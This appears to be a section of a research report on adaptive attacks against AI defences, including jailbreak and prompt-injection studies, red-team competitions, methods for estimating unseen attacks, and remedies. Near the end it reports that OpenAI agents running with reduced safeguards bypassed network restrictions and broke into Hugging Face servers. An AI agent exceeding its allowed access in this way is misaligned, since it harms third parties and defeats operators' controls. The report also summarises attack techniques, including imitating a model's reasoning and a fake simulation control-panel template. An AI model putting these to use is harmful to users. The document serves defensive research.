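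In the second game, Shin played to protect the lead he had been given rather than to set a ring trap, so the match provides little evidence about whether KataGo's old weakness remains. It does show how quickly a human opponent can change plans, since Shin changed his after only one loss.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on language models

A Go adversary has a few hundred possible moves each turn, but someone attacking a language model can write almost anything. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences' developers had mostly tested them on stored attacks or on general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero.

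Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method for each defence and let it improve through feedback. Some attacks used reinforcement learning, some used a search that kept and modified the most promising attempts, and a few used the model's internal calculations. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition. More than 90% of adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

There were four kinds of defence. Some added instructions to the model's prompt. On a standard set of stored attacks, two of these let through as few as 1%, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Others trained the model on known attacks, and adaptive attacks raised the success rate against one of them from 2% to 96%. A third group used a separate program to filter out suspicious text. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth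 71% of the time. The last group relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about.

The results for training on known attacks are the most relevant to opponent populations. Nasr and colleagues compare them with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of manipulated images also failed against new manipulations. Training in that field gave meaningful protection only when it kept generating new attacks against the current model, and it protected only against the kinds of manipulation those attacks could use. *Position* (2025) describes the same history as a cycle in which each defence counters a particular attack and seldom resists other kinds.

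These results don't measure how likely a typical attack is to succeed. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attacks plenty of computing power, and they warn against using their figures to rank the defences. Automated attacks also missed some weaknesses. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

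Newer models seem harder to attack, but adaptive attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that campaigns of 50,000 fixed attempts, which disguised harmful requests in various ways, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. An automated search that revised its prompts succeeded about 5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 9% against Fable 5.1. Nasr and colleagues consider this kind of general-purpose search too weak for a convincing test, so an attacker who designed a method for these models might do better.

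The increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 seems to come largely from the newer model answering more of the prompts. But another attack, a single attempt at persuasion, rose from 0.4% to 7.6%, and the study found that answering more prompts could not explain that rise. A developer therefore can't assume that a new version will resist attacks as well as the previous one.

Training a detector on adaptive attacks would strengthen it against more varied attacks, according to *AutoDojo* (2026), a test that generates prompt injections to suit whatever defence it faces. But the test would then run the same search for attacks against the improved detector. The defences that held up best in its tests restrict where an agent may get the information it uses in an action, such as the address for an email, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. An attacker can't get around that kind of restriction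 just by rewording the attack.

### When real adversaries can practise on the defender

A sceptic could reply that few criminals have the advantages these adversaries had. Gleave and colleagues' blocker and Trident's planners practised against defenders that did not change. The first ring adversary needed 2,223 days of computation on one graphics processor, or about three weeks on a hundred.

An intruder on a company network usually can't practise like this, because each failed attempt might raise an alarm. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the intruder will be caught after about 20 attempts on average, and has only a 0.6% chance of making 100 undetected. Win rates from unlimited practice greatly overstate the threat from such an intruder.

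Other adversaries can practise as much as they like. Anyone can download KataGo or a language model with public weights and run it privately. A criminal can buy a commercial security program or a self-driving car and test it in private. A public chatbot is an intermediate case, since its operator can limit requests and look for suspicious ones, but an attacker can spread them over many accounts.

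Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults. This is sensible, but it also gives an attacker a fixed target until the next update.

An attacker without access to the defender may be able to practise on a similar system. Wang and colleagues' ring adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a weak player would normally have no chance. Human players have used the same trap against several other top programs. Once one attacker has done the search, others can copy the result with almost no effort.

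Keeping a defence secret only partly protects it. One of the hidden checks that Nasr and colleagues attacked failed 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. A company that keeps its network defender private, but trains it in a public simulator against the scripts supplied with it, may have a similar problem. An attacker could train another defender the same way and look for weaknesses that the two are likely to share.

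## Measuring and reducing what the population misses

Before release, developers can run the same kind of search against their defender that an attacker would. They also have several other ways to look for strategies missing from the population. Each test can reveal some gaps but not others.

### Training a fresh adversary

The most direct test is to freeze the finished defender and train a new adversary against it. Because each search gives only a lower bound on exploitability, the worst result from several searches matters more than the average. Suppose a guard covers only entrances A and B, and a developer trains five attackers. Four learn to attack A or B and succeed half the time, while the fifth finds entrance C and always succeeds. The average success rate is 60%, but the guard's worst-case rate is 100%. If the developer had trained only the first four attackers, the worst rate found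 would have been 50%.

Automated searches can miss weaknesses, so Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to also spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, because its designers often know best where it is weak.

The bound also depends on counting only attacks that actually succeed. Jain reports in *Securing Agents in the Wild* that simple automatic judges, such as programs that search for keywords, often mistake a safe refusal for a successful attack. Enough of these errors can make a defender look more exploitable than it is.

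### Leaving out a whole family of attacks

Suppose a developer has ten families of attack with 20 variants each, and holds back 20 of the 200 attacks for testing. If the developer picks them at random, an average of 18 variants from each family stay in training, so a defender can pass the test by recognising attacks similar to those it trained on. Holding back all 20 variants of one family is a harder test, and a better guide to how the defender will handle new kinds of attack. KataGo would probably have passed a test on randomly chosen ring positions, but it kept losing to new kinds of ring.

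An experiment with image classifiers shows how much the choice of test attacks matters. In *adversarial training*, a model learns from inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on images with small pixel changes. They then tested them on 18 of the 20 attack methods in a published set, leaving out the two that resembled the training attacks. Most of the adversarially trained classifiers were less robust to the 18 methods than they had been before the training. Testing them on more small pixel changes could not have revealed this.

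The developer should ideally repeat the test for every family, which takes ten training runs in the example. Even then, the test covers only families that somebody has thought of. The training and test attacks may also come from the same source. For instance, OpenAI kept all agentic coding out of GPT-5.6's robustness training, but the test attacks still came from GPT-Red.

### Using an independent generator

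A generator tends to miss the same kinds of attacks in testing as in training. If its reward discouraged attacks on entrance C, neither the training set nor the test set will include any. Attacks from another source can expose these gaps, as when GPT-6 Astra did worse on Gray Swan's attacks than on OpenAI's own.

A generator needs more than a different program to be independent. Two generators that use the same simulator will lack the same actions, and two that start from the same language model may miss the same ideas. Changing the reward, training data and search method also helps. The second generator doesn't have to be stronger than the first, and simple scripts can be useful if they behave differently from the defender's usual opponents.

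### MADRID's search for weaknesses in a football agent

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated 11-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing system and beat earlier programs by a wide margin. The paper's method, MADRID, searches for match situations in which another policy would do better than TiZero.

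MADRID uses a version of MAP-Elites, the grid search that keeps the best example in each cell. It divides the pitch into 160 areas according to the position of the ball, and has a separate layer of cells for each of 51 reference policies. These are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three scripted bots that come with the game. The search repeats five steps:

1. Pick a stored situation and its reference policy.
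2. Move the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. Let the reference policy play against TiZero from that position for up to 128 steps, then let TiZero play against itself from the same position.
4. Score each match as 1 for a goal, −1 for a goal conceded and 0 for neither. Subtract TiZero's score from the reference policy's, and average the difference over four repetitions.
5. Store the new situation if its cell is empty or holds one with a smaller difference.

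The difference estimates TiZero's regret in that situation. Apart from random error, it is a lower bound on the true regret, because the best possible policy might do better than the reference policy.

In random situations, the average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was the stronger player. In about 90% of the situations that MADRID found, a normally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policy scored against TiZero about 70% of the time.

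Some of TiZero's mistakes were basic, such as passing to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shooting into its own goal. In one case, three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball. TiZero's own players always sprint, so self-play had probably given it little practice against slow ones. TiZero also kept the ball in situations where even the easiest scripted bot passed to a better-placed teammate.

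These percentages don't show how often TiZero would fail in ordinary matches, because MADRID can move the outfield players and the ball anywhere, including into positions that a real match might never produce. The game also involves chance, so keeping the highest of many estimates, each based on four repetitions, favours lucky results. A developer should replay the stored situations before relying on their scores. Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero on these situations to future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether the search helps to remove the weaknesses it finds.

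### Inviting people to attack

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition whose scenarios OpenAI later used to test GPT-Red. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 language models. An attack succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. The participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

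Every model was vulnerable to some attacks. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded only 0.5% of the time, but at least one worked in 13 of its 37 scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate was 8.5%, and at least one attack worked in every scenario. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. People could reuse methods that had worked before, so this growth doesn't show that they kept inventing new ones.

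The organisers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful was imitating the model's own reasoning. GPT-Red also learned to do this, so human and generated attacks overlap. Nasr and colleagues' comparison, in which human competitors outperformed the automated search, is still the clearest evidence that people add something to generated attacks.

A competition can also benefit from one unusual participant. One person submitted all 63 attacks based on a template that told the model it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. With only small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If the organisers had admitted a random half of the participants, they would have had an even chance of leaving that person out.

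Successful attacks on robust models were especially useful for testing other models. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus. NIST, the US standards agency, says that competitions are particularly useful for models that already resist known stored attacks.

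*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Some of their attacks also worked on models outside the competition.

Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a criminal might not have. But the model had only one turn to respond, so the results don't cover attackers who build up trust over several messages.

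Even if every attack in a competition fails, a later one could succeed. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts failed. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, above 0.05%, the probability of at least one success would have been more than 95%. The result therefore suggests a low success rate for attackers like those who took part, but Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

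### Estimating how many attacks are still unseen

Suppose a generator has produced 200 successful attacks, and 12 types of attack appear exactly once among them. Remove one of the 200 at random. Its type will be missing from the other 199 only if it was one of those 12, which has a probability of 12/200. The chance that the generator's next successful attack will be of a new type is about the same:

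$$\hat{U} = \frac{s}{n} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%$$

Here $s$ is the number of types seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of attacks. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing developed and I. J. Good published. *STADS* (2018) applies it to *fuzzing*, which automatically tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs, to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new.

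The estimate is slightly too high on average, because 200 attacks leave a little less unseen than 199, but it can be too low in a particular sample. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) simulated samples of 25 draws from 20 equally common types. The estimate averaged 29.3% and the true unseen share averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true share in only 53% of samples.

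The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If the competition's organisers counted each of their 27 strategies as one type, probably none would appear only once, and the estimate would be zero. If they counted every different wording as a type, nearly all would appear only once, and the estimate would be close to 100%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh warn in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) that merging types makes coverage look better than it is. For training a defender, it makes sense to group attacks that the same defence would stop.

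Repeats need careful handling too. If a developer deletes duplicates before counting, every attack appears exactly once and the estimate is useless. But the calculation assumes independent draws, and 63 copies of one person's template are not independent. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) has a formula for judging how many distinct attacks a collection really contains:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j \rho_{ij}}$$

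Here $w_i$ is the weight on attack $i$, and $\rho_{ij}$ ranges from 0, when two attacks share no distinctive components, to 1, when their components are identical. Attacks that never succeed get no weight. With equal weights, three identical attacks and one unrelated attack count as $16/10 = 1.6$ attacks instead of four.

None of these corrections helps if the real adversary draws from a different source. The 6% applies only to the next attack from the same generator. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make the same point about software: a fuzzer's estimate describes what the fuzzer will find next, not what users will encounter. If the generator cannot imitate a phone call to the help desk, an intruder who makes one is certain to be using a new type of attack. Generating another 10,000 attacks might lower the estimate to zero without changing that risk. An adversary who knows what the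 defender practised on can also deliberately choose a new type of attack, so there is no fixed probability to estimate.

The estimate is still useful for deciding where to look next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) calculates it separately for each of several sources to judge which is most likely to supply something new. If the estimate is 6% for a generator and 30% for a human competition, the developer will probably learn more from another competition, although each attack may cost more.

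### Which remedy addresses which cause

Once a test has revealed a gap, the right repair depends on which of the five causes in the previous section is to blame.

| Remedy | Cause that it addresses |
|---|---|
| Start the generator from scripts and incident reports | The search never finds the strategy, or the developer wrongly ruled it out |
| Add actions to the simulator | The simulator has no such action |
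| Train on attacks found after deployment | The adversary adapts to the finished defender |
| Disturb the model's internal state in training | The search never finds the strategy, or the defender rarely trains against it |
| Limit what the defender can lose | None, but it reduces the harm from all five |

If the population already contains the strategy and the defender only neglects it, the simplest remedy is to make it appear more often in training.

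### Starting from scripts and incident reports

A generator that starts from a known attack doesn't have to rediscover it. In the earlier example of a 20-step attack with five options at each step, an incident report that supplied the first 15 steps would improve the odds of completing the attack by chance from one in 95 trillion to one in 3,125. A report can also correct the developer's assumptions. For example, if it shows that burglars have used ladders, the developer shouldn't penalize the simulated attacker for climbing.

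*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a hybrid of this kind, an attacker that tests AI agents and can combine skills from a library. In tests on customer-management software, it usually found a successful attack after only two to five rounds of revision. No single skill worked best everywhere, which supports giving the generator a varied library. OpenAI found that GPT-Red readily follows a few examples or a general description of a strategy, so people can direct it towards attacks it might not have tried otherwise.

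This is evidence that libraries help generators find attacks, but not that they make the defender more robust. The generator may also stay too close to the library's examples, so a cautious developer would start only some of the searches from the library.

### Adding actions to the simulator

If the simulator lacks an action, as with the unguarded window, the developer has to add it. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-Red an image generator. In one scenario, GPT-Red produced a realistic receipt from the coffee shop in the user's task, with a web address for sending out stolen data. But a new action is useful only if the attacker practises with it, and *GPT-Red* reports that the attacker has had less training with images than with text.

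Adding actions also makes the search harder. Going from five options to six at each of 20 steps multiplies the number of possible sequences by about 38. An attack that was impossible in the old simulator may now be possible but very hard to find.

### Learning from attacks after deployment

A developer can also keep updating the defender after release. OpenAI does this for its Atlas browser agent when its automated attacker finds a weakness. Competitions can supply further attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the successful attacks on its own models and plan to run new competitions every quarter.

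Frequent updates give an adversary less time to study a fixed target, but each update may stop only the attack that prompted it. KataGo's developers had this problem with rings, and *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) warns that a software repair can stop the original exploit and still fail against a later attack. After each update, the developer should therefore replay the old attack and train a new adversary against the updated defender.

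The developer also has to notice the attack. In the competition, a successful attack left the user with a normal-looking reply. A company that learned about attacks only from users' complaints would probably miss most attacks of this kind, so it also needs to check what its agents did.

### Latent adversarial training

An attack misleads a neural network by changing the numbers that the network computes between input and output. *Latent adversarial training* changes these internal numbers directly, without needing an input that would cause the change. The method might therefore protect against attacks that no one has discovered.

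Casper and colleagues split the network into two parts. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x_i$ into internal numbers, and the second part, $g$, turns those numbers into an answer. If $y_i$ is the correct answer, the training objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner step searches for the disturbance $\delta_i$ within the size limit $\epsilon$ that causes the largest error $L$. The outer step then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce that error. Ordinary adversarial training adds the disturbance to $x_i$ instead.

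In the test against 18 unfamiliar attacks, latent training always gave the best compromise between robustness and ordinary accuracy. In text classification, its advantage on a similar measure was only about 1%. Casper and colleagues also tried to remove hidden triggers they had planted in a language model. Latent training did better than ordinary adversarial training with one data set and worse with another, and both methods sometimes made the triggers harder to remove. The results depended on which layer the researchers perturbed. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, and they did not test jailbreaks.

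Later researchers adapted the method to stop jailbreaks. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version that pairs each harmful request with a harmful answer and a harmless one. The disturbance pushes the model towards the harmful answer, and training pushes it back towards the harmless one. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that most such methods use only a narrow set of harmful answers, so training keeps exposing the model to similar disturbances, which recreates the coverage gap inside the model. The paper's method needs no fixed harmful answers and made models more resistant to jailbreaks without making them refuse too many borderline requests.

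Latent training can change how a defender responds to what it observes, but it can't give the defender new actions, such as guarding the window.

### Limiting the possible loss

The last remedy limits the damage an attack can do, so it doesn't require anyone to predict the attack. If a shopping agent can spend at most $50 a day without a person's approval, even an attack that always works can't make it spend more than that. Without the limit, an attack that succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts but takes $100,000 causes an average loss of $100 per attempt.

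Dziemian and colleagues recommend restricting what agents can do and preventing untrusted text from controlling their actions, because the same attacks worked across many scenarios and models. This suggests a weakness that training individual models may not remove. Willison still advises against using an agent where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, even though training has made such attacks much harder.

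Limits make the agent less useful, because someone has to approve every legitimate purchase above $50. They also cover only the losses they were designed for, so the spending limit would not stop the agent from revealing a customer's address.

An adversary may also get around the limit itself. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents, running with reduced safeguards, used previously unknown vulnerabilities to bypass network restrictions and break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A spending limit is therefore safer if the bank enforces it than if software on the agent's machine does.
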